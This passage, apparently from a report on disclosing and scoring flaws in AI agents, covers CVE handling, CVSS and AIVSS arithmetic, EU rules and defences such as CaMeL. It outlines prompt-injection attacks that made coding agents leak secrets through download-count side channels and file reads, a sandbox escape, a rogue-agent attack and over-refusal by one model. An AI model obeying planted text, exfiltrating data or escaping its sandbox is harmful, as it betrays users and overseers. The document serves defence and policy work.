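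The advisory credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, not Guan's team, so it was not a late notice for Comment and Control. Unlike the earlier response, it addresses users who pin a version. They should upgrade to version 0.39.1 and check their settings, because the fix changes how Gemini CLI behaves and may break existing jobs.

The CVE identifier followed two months later. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) describes only the problem with settings files. A team that read the CVE record but not the advisory would install the right version but would not learn about the prompt injection, and might not realize that it also had to review its list of permitted commands.

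The Claude Code flaw came from a list of websites the agent could visit without asking. The list included all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models and files. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), planted text could make the agent request particular files from an attacker's page there. Hugging Face counts these requests as downloads, so the attacker could read stolen data from the pattern of counts. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until it was fixed in 2.1.163. CISA knew of no exploitation when GitHub, acting as the CNA, published the record. GitLab's own notice, *Claude Code* (2026), is dated six days earlier.

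This was the last of three flaws that Meged found in Claude Code's GitHub software, each after Anthropic had repaired the one before. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to a command line, Meged stole secrets through file-reading commands, which needed no approval. The CVE record describes only the third flaw. Meged's work also covered OpenAI's Codex, where one stage of an automated job could write instructions that a later stage with more authority would trust. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the instruction file as untrusted input. However, Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, notes that customers with similar workflows may remain vulnerable.

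Publication still varied from case to case. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* describes a flaw that let Claude Code connect to sites its owner had blocked. Anthropic fixed it on 31 March, after more than five months, without announcing the fix. Guan reported the same flaw three days later and made it public in May. GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows had a weakness similar to that of the three agents in Comment and Control. In *GitLost*, Levi describes how an issue in an organisation's public repository could make the agent reveal data from the organisation's private repositories.

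### A standard report and a shared channel

Guan's team had to file separate reports with Anthropic, Google and GitHub, and each company assessed the report it received by different criteria. A year earlier, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues had proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). AI companies would accept reports of safety problems as well as security flaws, on a common form, and a coordination centre would pass each report to every company the problem might affect.

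Their form asks for the system and its version, the time and session in which the flaw appeared, a description, the policy it violates, and estimates of its severity and frequency. A report of a security vulnerability should include a proof of concept. For a problem that appears only in some runs, the reporter should supply examples, the material needed to repeat the test, and a statistical argument. A statistical argument would have suited the Copilot report, since a success rate over many runs is harder to dismiss than one demonstration.

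A coordination centre is most useful when many products share a weakness. After Guan's first report in October 2025, such a centre could have asked every maker of a GitHub agent to check for the same weakness. Instead, Guan's team tested the other agents one by one.

Companies have adopted parts of the proposal separately. OpenAI takes reports about both model behaviour and security flaws, but through different channels. Lbath and colleagues found two bounty programmes that now require proof with every report, though nobody has measured the effect. The vendors had no shared channel in any of the 2026 cases above.

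Better reports matter more now that AI finds flaws faster than people can review them. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid more than $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million paid to 344 researchers, and that Apple limited how many reports one researcher may file. Many reports lead to no fix. By November, outside maintainers had fixed 165, or 5%, of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic reported directly to them, according to Lbath and colleagues. The share was 25% for reports that a specialist firm had reviewed first, and 94% for Google's Big Sleep, which sends far fewer reports.

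These programmes differ in their targets, the severity of the flaws and how long maintainers have had to respond, so the gap doesn't prove that careful reports get more fixes. But every report takes time to check, and a report on an agent takes longer than most if the maintainer has to repeat the attack many times.

### Legal protection for researchers

Testing an agent can look like an attack on it. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy applies only to prosecution, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It also covers only security research, and may not protect a researcher who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice.

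Longpre and colleagues therefore asked companies to promise not to take legal action against people who follow published testing rules. US copyright law offers no general alternative, because in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI trustworthiness research from the ban on bypassing technical access controls. In January 2026, HackerOne, the bounty platform through which Guan reported to Anthropic and GitHub, published a model safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing of their AI systems as authorised, including tests for problems other than security flaws.

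Such a promise covers only the company's own systems, which is a serious limit for agents. A model maker can permit a researcher to plant text in a test repository, but it can't permit them to plant it in a stranger's project or read the mail of a customer whose agent follows it. The safest approach is for the researcher to own everything the agent touches. Guan's published demonstration of the attack on Claude used a repository set up for the purpose. Meged's tests on the companies' own repositories gave stronger evidence about real installations, but they depended more on the companies' permission.

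### Whether AI makes secrecy pointless

Coordinated disclosure relies on an embargo, the period in which only the finder and the vendor know about the flaw. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy argues that embargoes have become less effective because AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. He concludes that projects need to repair and release software faster.

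Such clues are common in open-source projects, where anyone can read a code change before it is released. When Anthropic fixed Claude Code's sandbox, the change was public four days before users could install the new version.

Lbath and colleagues confirm that AI models can develop attacks from public information. Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for web browsers within hours of being given a public fix. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using information that was public on the day of each release. The researchers then looked for the effects of this capability in a decade of public records.

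| Measure | Earlier years | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New CVE records, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
| Median days from report to fix, Zero Day Initiative | 96 to 119 each year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median days from CVE record to listing as exploited | 2 to 5 each year since 2022 | Within the same range |
| Median days from CVE record to first public exploit code | 1 to 2 from 2020 to 2025 | 5 |

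The number of flaws more than doubled, while the times hardly changed. If attackers were regularly using AI to break embargoes, more flaws should appear in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on or before the day of their CVE record. The share that do has stayed between 24% and 30% since 2022. The security company Mandiant, however, reports that the first attack came 63 days after a fix in 2018 and 2019, but an estimated seven days before it in 2025. Most of that change had happened by 2023, before language models were finding flaws in real software.

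The times to a fix include only flaws that somebody fixed, and the exploitation figures stop with records published in mid-July. The median time to a fix in the most recent quarter was 148 days, above the Zero Day Initiative's own 120-day deadline, but that figure is based on 28 cases. Lbath and colleagues also can't tell whether defenders are keeping up or attackers have yet to use these tools widely. Agent flaws can also be missing from the catalogue, because it lists only flaws with a CVE. If somebody had used Comment and Control to steal credentials, none of these measures would have changed.

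An embargo also fails if someone else finds the same flaw independently. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery during an embargo of $d$ days is

$$q(d) = 1 - (1 - 0.057)^{d/365},$$

or about 1.4% for 90 days. Suppose AI made rediscovery ten times as fast, which is an illustration and not a measurement. The chance would rise to about 13% for 90 days, but an embargo of 30 days would bring it down to 5%. Faster discovery is therefore a reason to shorten embargoes well before it is a reason to abandon them. React's developers managed with four days between the report and the fix.

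A short embargo suits agents only if the vendor can do something useful in that time. Restricting a tool or warning users may take days, while a redesign such as the one GitHub was considering for Copilot may take much longer.

### What EU law now requires

Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that malicious actors have exploited, and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must send the reports to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

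| Stage | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. These duties extend to products already on the market.

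The Act covers software that companies supply commercially in the EU and any remote processing the software needs to work. It would normally cover a coding agent that customers install, along with the company servers the agent depends on. It generally doesn't cover an agent that is only an online service. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, which could easily describe a model's tendency to follow planted instructions.

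Even so, the current duties would probably not have produced a warning about Comment and Control. They begin only when a manufacturer has reliable evidence of malicious exploitation, and a good-faith demonstration by researchers doesn't count. Microsoft had seen attackers try to inject prompts, but those attempts don't prove that any attack succeeded.

From 11 December 2027, a broader duty will require manufacturers to maintain a coordinated disclosure policy and to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix, although they may delay publication to give users time to install it. A company that fixed a flaw in an installed agent would then have to publish a notice even if nobody had exploited the flaw, and could not fix it without telling anyone, as Anthropic did with its sandbox in March.

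## Advisories, identifiers and severity scores for agent flaws

Most large organisations run too much software to read every security notice, so they use scanners that compare their installed software with published vulnerability records. Whether a scanner flags a flaw in an agent depends on who recorded the flaw, in which database, and how completely.

### Reading one record

GCVE (2026) reproduces the record for CVE-2026-53843, a flaw in how OpenClaw ended a device's access. An owner can pair other devices with OpenClaw and later revoke a device's token, which should lock that device out. In the affected versions, a session from pairing could survive the revocation, and the device could use it to regain access without the owner's approval.

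| Field | Entry | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | All before 2026.5.26 | VulnCheck |
| Weakness | CWE-613, insufficient session expiration | VulnCheck |
| Severity | 8.8 under CVSS 3.1, 8.7 under CVSS 4.0 | VulnCheck |
| Exploitation | None | CISA |
| Automatable | No | CISA |
| Technical impact | Total | CISA |
| Beta releases affected | Two, both of 2026.5.26 | National Vulnerability Database |

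VulnCheck, the security company that also assigned the REMS identifier, acted as the CNA. OpenClaw's own GitHub advisory was public on 28 May, and VulnCheck published the CVE record, which links to it, on 16 June. During the 19 days between, a scanner that reads only CVE records could not have identified the flaw.

CISA's three entries follow Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which helps defenders decide how quickly to act. "None" means that CISA knew of no attacks and no public exploit code when it assessed the flaw on 17 June. "Total" means that a successful attacker gains full control of the vulnerable software. But the attacker needs a device that the owner once paired, which makes mass attacks difficult.

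A severity of 8.8 is therefore a poor guide to how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. On 11 November, its estimate for this flaw was 0.275%, higher than the estimates for only about a fifth of all CVEs.

### The dispute over 170 OpenClaw advisories

OpenClaw published over 200 GitHub advisories in about three weeks early in 2026, most without a CVE identifier. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes the argument that followed. VulnCheck asked a CVE working group to let it handle 170 of the advisories. VulnCheck used a custom called "DIBS", in which a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) announces that it will evaluate a vulnerability and may assign it an identifier, so that other CNAs don't duplicate the work.

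VulnCheck said that customers had asked for CVEs and that it wanted the flaws to have CVEs before attackers exploited them. It sells vulnerability data, so it had a commercial interest in whether the flaws got CVEs. It had already contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not reply, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

MITRE, which runs the CVE Program, refused the request. It said a CNA can call DIBS on a particular vulnerability that meets the program's criteria, but can't use it to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format. CNAs could still assign identifiers one at a time.

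Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore called MITRE's position pedantic, since someone had volunteered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, questioned why a flaw with a documented, public GitHub advisory needs a CVE identifier. He would treat many sources as equals instead of ranking one central list above the rest. Leonardo Lanzi, head of the Italian response team GARR-CERT, added that a central list is a single point of failure.

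The two sides partly agreed. Bressers accepted that the more mature security teams already use other identifiers, but said many organisations ignore anything without a CVE. Several lists can work well if each entry links to the matching entries in the others. Otherwise, every defender has to work out alone whether two notices describe the same flaw.

MITRE also had a better reason than procedure to be cautious, since an advisory does not always correspond to one vulnerability in the CVE sense. For example, OpenClaw's 13 advisories about changeable names came from one mistake that its developers repeated in separate adapters. A CNA would have to decide how many identifiers those advisories needed, and a bulk claim would only postpone that decision.

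### How many have a CVE now

VulnCheck later assigned identifiers individually. Its record for CVE-2026-28475, which GCVE (2026) also reproduces, dates from 5 March and covers a single OpenClaw advisory. The company has ample capacity for this work, since GCVE counted 7,824 of its records in 180 days, or about 43 a day.

AKAOMA's *openclaw CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* (2026) counted five OpenClaw CVEs on 15 February. Radical Notion, another site that compiles CVE records, now counts 680 across all OpenClaw products, including the skill marketplace and a Windows component. Its page for the main software package, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, lists 401. Both figures are rough, and neither shows how many of the original 170 advisories it includes. The project has also published many more advisories since March, so dividing either figure by 170 would give a meaningless percentage.

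Hundreds of OpenClaw flaws now have CVEs despite MITRE's earlier refusal. None of the 680 appears in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Public exploits exist for 11 of the 401.

### What scanners miss

A scanner starts with an inventory of installed software and version numbers. For each item, it looks for a record with the same product name and an affected range that includes the installed version. If a company runs OpenClaw 2026.5.20 and the scanner's database contains CVE-2026-53843, the scanner reports a match and names the version that fixes the flaw. Without that record, it reports nothing, just as it would for safe software.

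According to Gooding, whose employer Socket sells tools for checking open-source code, most corporate scanners, patch-management systems and compliance rules rely on CVEs. They may all miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory.

GitHub's alerts fill only part of the gap, because GitHub staff must review an advisory before alerts go out. Gooding cites a study of more than 288,000 advisories that found only about 8% had been reviewed. But many of the rest were imported from the National Vulnerability Database and already have CVEs. These have the opposite problem, because developers who rely on GitHub's alerts get no warning about them despite the CVE.

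Name changes can also make it harder to match advisories with CVE records. OpenClaw has changed its name twice, and some databases list its flaws under the older names. Security engineer Jerry Gamblin built a tracker that accounts for these changes and compares OpenClaw's advisories with the CVE list every hour. It also finds advisories on OpenClaw's own page that have not yet reached GitHub's central database.

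Combining several flaws in one record also causes problems. If an update fixes two of the three flaws in a record, a scanner will be wrong whether it marks the record as fixed or unfixed. In August 2026, the CVE Board discussed a CNA that had combined flaws this way and gave rising numbers and efficiency as its reasons. Board members generally agreed to reinforce the rule of one record per vulnerability.

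### Scoring one injection in two deployments

CVSS builds its base score from how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much harm results. Version 3.1 converts each judgement into a number. If the harm stays within the vulnerable component's own authority, the calculation is

$$X = 8.22 \times V \times K \times P \times U, \qquad Y = 6.42\,[1-(1-C)(1-I)(1-A)],$$

$$\text{score} = \min(X + Y,\ 10), \text{ rounded up to one decimal place.}$$

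The first line multiplies values for the attack vector ($V$), attack complexity ($K$), privileges required ($P$) and user interaction ($U$). $C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. If all three are zero, the score is zero.

Suppose an agent processes new mail automatically and obeys instructions in a stranger's email. One company lets the agent only read and label messages, and blocks every route for sending data out. Another gives the same agent a command line under the user's account.

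| Metric | Agent that labels mail | Agent with a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network, 0.85 | Network, 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low, 0.77 | Low, 0.77 |
| Privileges required | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| User interaction | None, 0.85 | None, 0.85 |
| Confidentiality loss | None, 0 | High, 0.56 |
| Integrity loss | Low, 0.22 | High, 0.56 |
| Availability loss | None, 0 | High, 0.56 |
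| Exploitability ($X$) | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Impact ($Y$) | 1.41 | 5.87 |
| Score | 5.3, medium | 9.8, critical |

The email, the model and the model's mistake are identical. The permissions account for the whole difference of 4.5 points.

A maker has to publish one base score for all its customers. CVSS guidance tells scorers to assume the configuration that the attack needs, so the maker would probably publish 9.8. The first company could then lower the score to 5.3 using CVSS's environmental metrics, which adjust a score to local conditions, but only if it knows what its agent is allowed to do. A company that uses the published score unadjusted may interrupt its staff's work to deal with a flaw that, in its own setup, only mislabels an email.

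### What the score leaves out

CVSS has no field for how often an attack works. The closest field, attack complexity, has only two values. Changing it from "low" to "high" lowers the scores in the table to 3.7 and 8.1, so an injection that works 60% of the time and one that works 1% of the time can differ by at most 1.7 points. They may get the same score if a scorer considers both easy to attempt. Equal scores could be right for a persistent attacker, since repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate.

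Scorers also have to judge whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component. This is hard for agents because most of what an attacker wants is in other systems, such as the mailbox or customer database. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, judging that the harm did spread and that there was a slight loss of integrity. A scorer who disagreed on both points would give the same attack 7.5. In the table above, the agent with a command line would score 10.0 if its harm were judged to spread.

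Version 4.0 replaces this yes-or-no judgement with separate ratings for the vulnerable system and for any other affected systems. VulnCheck rated every effect of CVE-2026-53843 on other systems as "none". That may be fair for the session flaw itself, but an OpenClaw installation usually has credentials for its owner's other accounts.

Each score also covers only one flaw. The three OpenClaw flaws were each rated moderate or high, but together they let an attacker run any command. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked for CVE data to show how flaws combine when the combination changes the real risk.

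Trained assessors often disagree about severity scores, even for ordinary software. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, summarises an inspector general's report in which scores from NIST, the US standards agency, matched those of independent assessors 12% of the time. If a match means the same number to one decimal place, disagreement over a single metric would prevent one, so the result does not make the scores useless. However, an 8.7 cannot be confidently ranked above an 8.6.

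Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, especially if the reporter asks a model directly for a score. Models may do better when they assess each CVSS metric against its written criteria and the formula calculates the score. This approach is worth trying for agent flaws, where the reporter can attach a list of the agent's permissions and require the model to use it to justify each impact rating.

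### AIVSS and Microsoft's scale

The security group OWASP has proposed the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to add what CVSS omits about agents. In an early draft, version 0.5 of 2025, a scorer rates ten traits of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1. They include autonomy, tool use, memory, changing identities, contact with other agents and unpredictable behaviour. With $B$ for the CVSS base score, $R$ for the sum of the ten ratings and $m$ for a multiplier that reflects how developed the known exploits are,

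$$\text{AIVSS} = \frac{B + R}{2} \times m.$$

If the labelling agent's traits add up to 3, those of the agent with a command line add up to 7, and $m = 1$, AIVSS gives about 4.2 and 8.4, lower than the CVSS scores of 5.3 and 9.8. The draft uses CVSS 4.0, so this only illustrates the arithmetic. Averaging lowers the score whenever $R$ is smaller than $B$, so a critical flaw keeps its score only in an agent with nearly every risky trait. This is odd for a system meant to capture extra danger.

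Averaging also halves the differences between flaws in the same agent. The traits belong to the agent, so $R$ barely changes from one flaw to the next, and two flaws that are four points apart under CVSS end up two points apart. A team choosing what to fix first would learn less from AIVSS than from CVSS. I think the ten traits are more useful as a checklist for comparing agents before buying one. A later formula could avoid both problems by letting the traits raise the CVSS score but never lower it.

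Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems is simpler and has no formula. Microsoft rates an injection as critical if an attacker can steal another user's data, or take privileged actions as that user, without the user doing anything. EchoLeak fits this level. If the user has to click or otherwise take part, the rating falls one level, to important.

This scale is based directly on the agent's powers, so the labelling agent would not reach the top two levels. It is also easier to apply consistently than a formula with many inputs. But its levels are so coarse that theft of one calendar entry and theft of a whole customer database can receive the same rating. It does not include a success rate either.

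### Flaws and types of attack

A security team may see EchoLeak described by a CVE identifier, a weakness number, a technique from MITRE's ATLAS and an entry in an OWASP top ten. The CVE identifier refers to one flaw, which may have a fix, in one product with an owner, while the others refer to kinds of mistake or attack, which no update can remove.

ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out, and includes real and experimental cases. Indirect prompt injection is one technique, and an attack like EchoLeak combines it with others. Defenders can use ATLAS to plan a test or to check whether their monitoring would detect each stage.

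The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, is a shorter list of risks, written for people who design and review agents. The following is one reasonable way to sort some familiar cases.

| Case | CVE identifier | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Agent goal hijack |
| Semantic Kernel's search filter | CVE-2026-26030 | Unexpected code execution |
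| OpenClaw's surviving session | CVE-2026-53843 | Identity and privilege abuse |
| A false note in one user's agent memory | None | Memory and context poisoning |
| Mythos 5's attack on a real software project | None | Rogue agents |

Lists of types are useful because they cover failures that can't have a CVE, such as those in the last two rows. A designer who studied only CVE records would overlook these failures. But a scanner can't search for "agent goal hijack", and a company that has addressed all ten categories may still be running a version of OpenClaw with a known flaw.

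The categories also overlap. The Semantic Kernel attack began with an injected instruction, so a reviewer could equally classify it as goal hijack. Incident counts per category therefore depend on whether reviewers classify attacks by how they start or how they end.

### More records than people can check

The number of new CVEs in 2026 has already passed two forecasts from early in the year. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of 50,000 from an international association of response teams and one of about 70,000 from Gamblin. By November, *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) was reporting a forecast of 96,000. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records up to October, which would mean roughly 108,000 for the year if the pace holds.

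The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, used to enrich every CVE record with details such as standard product names and a second severity score. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. On 15 April, NIST (2026) announced that it would concentrate on the flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm. It still lists the rest, but labels them "lowest priority" and has no schedule for enriching them. Users can ask by email for a particular record to be enriched.

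NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March into an unscheduled category, and stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the CNA had supplied one. According to *Policy Pulse*, about 80% of records already have a score when they arrive. Losing NIST's second score may matter more for agents than for other software, because an agent flaw's score depends so much on how the scorer interprets the agent's permissions. VulnCheck supplied the only scores for the OpenClaw record.

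NIST's NVD had marked that record as analysed by 18 June, two days after publication, and listed the two affected beta releases by name. A flaw in a less popular agent may go unanalysed indefinitely, and a scanner that relies on the NVD's product names could then miss it even though it has a CVE.

In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). CISA, which funds the CVE Program, followed in September with a plan for better records. Experts were sceptical, partly because the plan did not address software identifiers (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). When a product changes its name, as OpenClaw has, whether a scanner finds its flaws depends on those identifiers.

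### What the July forum found

The CVE Program's forum on 30 July discussed the use of AI to find flaws. Many participants described a sharp rise in reports, in some cases tenfold or more, with more duplicates and false alarms. They said the main bottleneck was checking reports rather than finding flaws. Some said that obviously bad reports were disappearing, but that the polished ones replacing them took just as long to disprove.

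AI also saved some people work, such as drafting records and reproducing flaws. Researchers were generally more positive about automation than open-source maintainers, who tended to report little relief. The survey can't show how typical these experiences are, because the organisers treated it as a trial and people with overloaded queues may have been the most likely to attend.

Gamblin argued there against talk of an apocalypse. The CVE list exists to name flaws, he said, and it is growing partly because more organisations are looking for them. Robert Hansen of the company Rude Evidence made the related point that disclosures are growing much faster than the number of flaws attackers use. Both arguments are sound for someone deciding what to patch first, but they are less reassuring for a maintainer, who has to read a report before knowing whether it matters.

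Chris Nims of the bank Capital One suggested spending less time deciding whether a flaw is exploitable, because engineers can take longer to debate that than to fix the flaw. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he described needed no human changes. For agents, this approach suits flaws in ordinary code better than prompt injection.

### The pilot for frontier AI companies

The CVE Program's pilot lets selected AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other organisations' products. CISA official Lindsey Cerkovnik described it as covering flaws that the companies find using their own models (GovExec, 2026). The flaws can be in any product, such as a web browser or an operating system. A flaw in an agent qualifies only if a participating company's AI research finds it, so a person who discovers a prompt injection in an email agent has to use the ordinary process.

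By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found through AI research to maintainers, who had fixed 629 of them. The findings had led to 733 CVEs and GitHub advisories.

The pilot runs for six months and ends with a formal review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person validate each finding. They should propose a fix where feasible, unless the maintainer has said that such proposals are unwelcome. They also have to follow rules about who names the flaw:

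- If the product's maker is a CNA, the AI company may not assign an identifier.
- If the product's security policy names another CNA, the AI company has to work with that CNA first, unless its terms make this impossible.
- If the maker is not a CNA, the AI company must tell it that it can choose any CNA. After 72 hours, the AI company may assign the identifier and publish the record itself, provided no other CNA has done so.

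The 72-hour rule keeps a silent or overloaded maintainer from leaving a flaw without an identifier. But three days is a short time for a volunteer, and publishing a record shows attackers where to look. The pilot separately requires companies to notify makers before disclosure and to minimise the time users spend exposed without a fix. A company that published every record at the 72nd hour, with no fix available, would follow the 72-hour rule but neglect the requirement to minimise exposure.

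CVE Board members confirmed in August that the pilot leaves the existing CNA rules unchanged. They also asked a small group to examine unresolved questions about scope, duplicate findings and credit, according to the board's minutes of 19 August. Duplicates seem likely because several companies may run similar models on the same popular software within days of each other.

The pilot will change little for agents from large companies, because makers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic are CNAs and keep the right to assign CVEs to flaws in their own products. It could matter more for small open-source agents. If a participating company's model found a new flaw in an agent whose maintainers were content with GitHub's identifiers, the company could assign the flaw a CVE three days after contacting the maintainers. The pilot would not have settled the argument over OpenClaw's 170 advisories,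 which concerned flaws that were already public.

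## Fixing agent flaws, from reworded prompts to restricted loops

A CVE record usually names a fixed version. For an agent, that fix may range from one extra sentence in a prompt to a redesign of the whole loop, and the protection it provides varies just as widely. The changes Google and Anthropic made after Comment and Control were at the small end of this range.

Planted instructions cause harm only if the model writes a harmful tool call and the software then carries it out, so

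$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call}) \times P(\text{carried out} \mid \text{call}).$$

Better wording, training and filters reduce $P(\text{call})$. Developers can estimate this probability only by attacking the agent, and the estimate may not hold for a different attacker. Narrower permissions, human approval and isolation reduce the other factor, which depends largely on ordinary code that developers can inspect and test. A different loop structure can reduce both.

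### What each repair protects

| Repair | Step it guards | What still gets through | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions | The model's choice of action | Any text that sways the model anyway | Very little |
| Model training | The model's choice of action | New or rare attacks, and false data | Some refusals of harmless tasks |
| Input filters | Reading | Attacks that look like ordinary text | Delay, and some lost messages |
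| Fewer tools and narrower credentials | Acting | Misuse of the remaining powers | Tasks that need the missing powers |
| Human approval | The moment before an action | Harmful actions that a person approves | Interruptions, and no unattended runs |
| Isolation of the runtime | The effects of an action | Harm inside the sandbox or over permitted connections | No access to files and services outside |
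| A restructured loop | The influence of what the agent reads on what it does next | False data in places the design allows | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |

Rewording a prompt is quick and easy, but which instructions are followed still depends on the model. Training has helped more. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran the same 949 attacks on several models without any added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against the older GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. But a cautious model can also refuse harmless tasks, as Claude Fable 5 often did in the same study, possibly because the test environment resembled an attack.

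Some filters do more than look for suspicious phrases. DataFilter, for example, uses a separate model to remove instructions that conflict with the user's request. Xu and Chen also describe firewalls between an agent and its tools, which can inspect what the tools return. Willison (2025) objects in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that even a filter with a 99% success rate is inadequate, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone.

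Removing tools or credentials works even when the model is fooled. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can approve payments under the agent's name, and the logs look normal. Narrower credentials would limit the damage, as would checking permissions at every call instead of once at startup. The Rule of Two similarly restricts which powers an agent can combine.

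Isolation protects whatever is outside the sandbox, but an agent usually needs some connection to the outside. GitHub's firewall for Copilot had to allow connections to GitHub itself, which gave the attackers a way out. Isolation also fails when a user turns it off, which the "local" modes in the GuardFall survey allowed.

Changing the loop's structure means giving up some of the agent's freedom. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" in exchange for security. Kim and colleagues rank workflows from fixed ones a developer writes to flexible ones the model makes up as it goes. A design called CaMeL falls between these, because a model writes a new workflow for each request but must finish writing it before the agent reads anything untrusted.

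### CaMeL: planning before reading

Google DeepMind published CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Its answers go into named variables, which the privileged model can refer to without receiving their contents.

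This prevents an email from adding a tool call, but the email can still corrupt the data in a call the user wanted. If the quarantined model has to find a colleague's address in meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes may get it to return a different address. CaMeL therefore adds rules about where data may go.

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. With $u$ for the user's request and $D$ for the tool descriptions, the plan is

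$$p \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, D).$$

In an ordinary loop, the agent chooses each action with everything it has read in its context. Here, it plans without seeing any emails or web pages. It does see tool descriptions, so a malicious description could still corrupt the plan.

An interpreter then runs the program and labels every value with its sources, $S$, and the people allowed to read it, $R$. When the program computes a value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, a cautious rule for the labels is

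$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

The new value keeps every source, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against a policy. An email policy might allow message $m$ to go to recipient $r$ only if every source in $S(r)$ is trusted and $r$ is in $R(m)$.

### An injected email under CaMeL

Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the day's messages about an office move and send the summary to the user's manager. The privileged model writes a plan with four steps.

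| Step | Source of the result | What a malicious email can change |
|---|---|---|
| Search today's mail for the office move | Mailbox, untrusted | Its own text |
| Have the quarantined model write a summary | Those messages, so untrusted | The summary |
| Look up the manager's address in the company directory | Directory, trusted | Nothing |
| Send the summary to that address | Both of the above | What the message says, but not who receives it |

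In one of the messages, an attacker instructs the reader to report that the move is cancelled and to forward the mailbox to an outside address. The quarantined model may follow the first instruction, so the manager may read that the move is cancelled. But the model can't forward anything, and the plan contains no step for doing so. The recipient comes from the directory, which the email can't affect.

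If the user instead asked the agent to send a reminder to the address in Bob's last email, injected text still couldn't add steps to the plan, but the recipient would come from untrusted text. In a similar example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the plan fixes the subject and body, so injected text can't change them, but the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted. A policy can then block the message or ask the user to approve the address.

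A stricter policy could also block untrusted text in the body of a message, but then the agent could never send a summary of anyone's email. The false summary therefore remains a risk under CaMeL, and somebody has to decide which other flows to allow. CaMeL's creators acknowledged that these policies are a burden to write and maintain, and that the system does not fully solve prompt injection.

CaMeL also handles some requests badly. If a user asks an agent to "do whatever this email asks", the steps depend on the email, so the privileged model can't plan them in advance. Even for simpler tasks, the plan has to cover every outcome, so developers must document the exact format of each tool's output.

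### Results in 2025 and 2026

CaMeL's creators wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo tests, which covered single agents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks.

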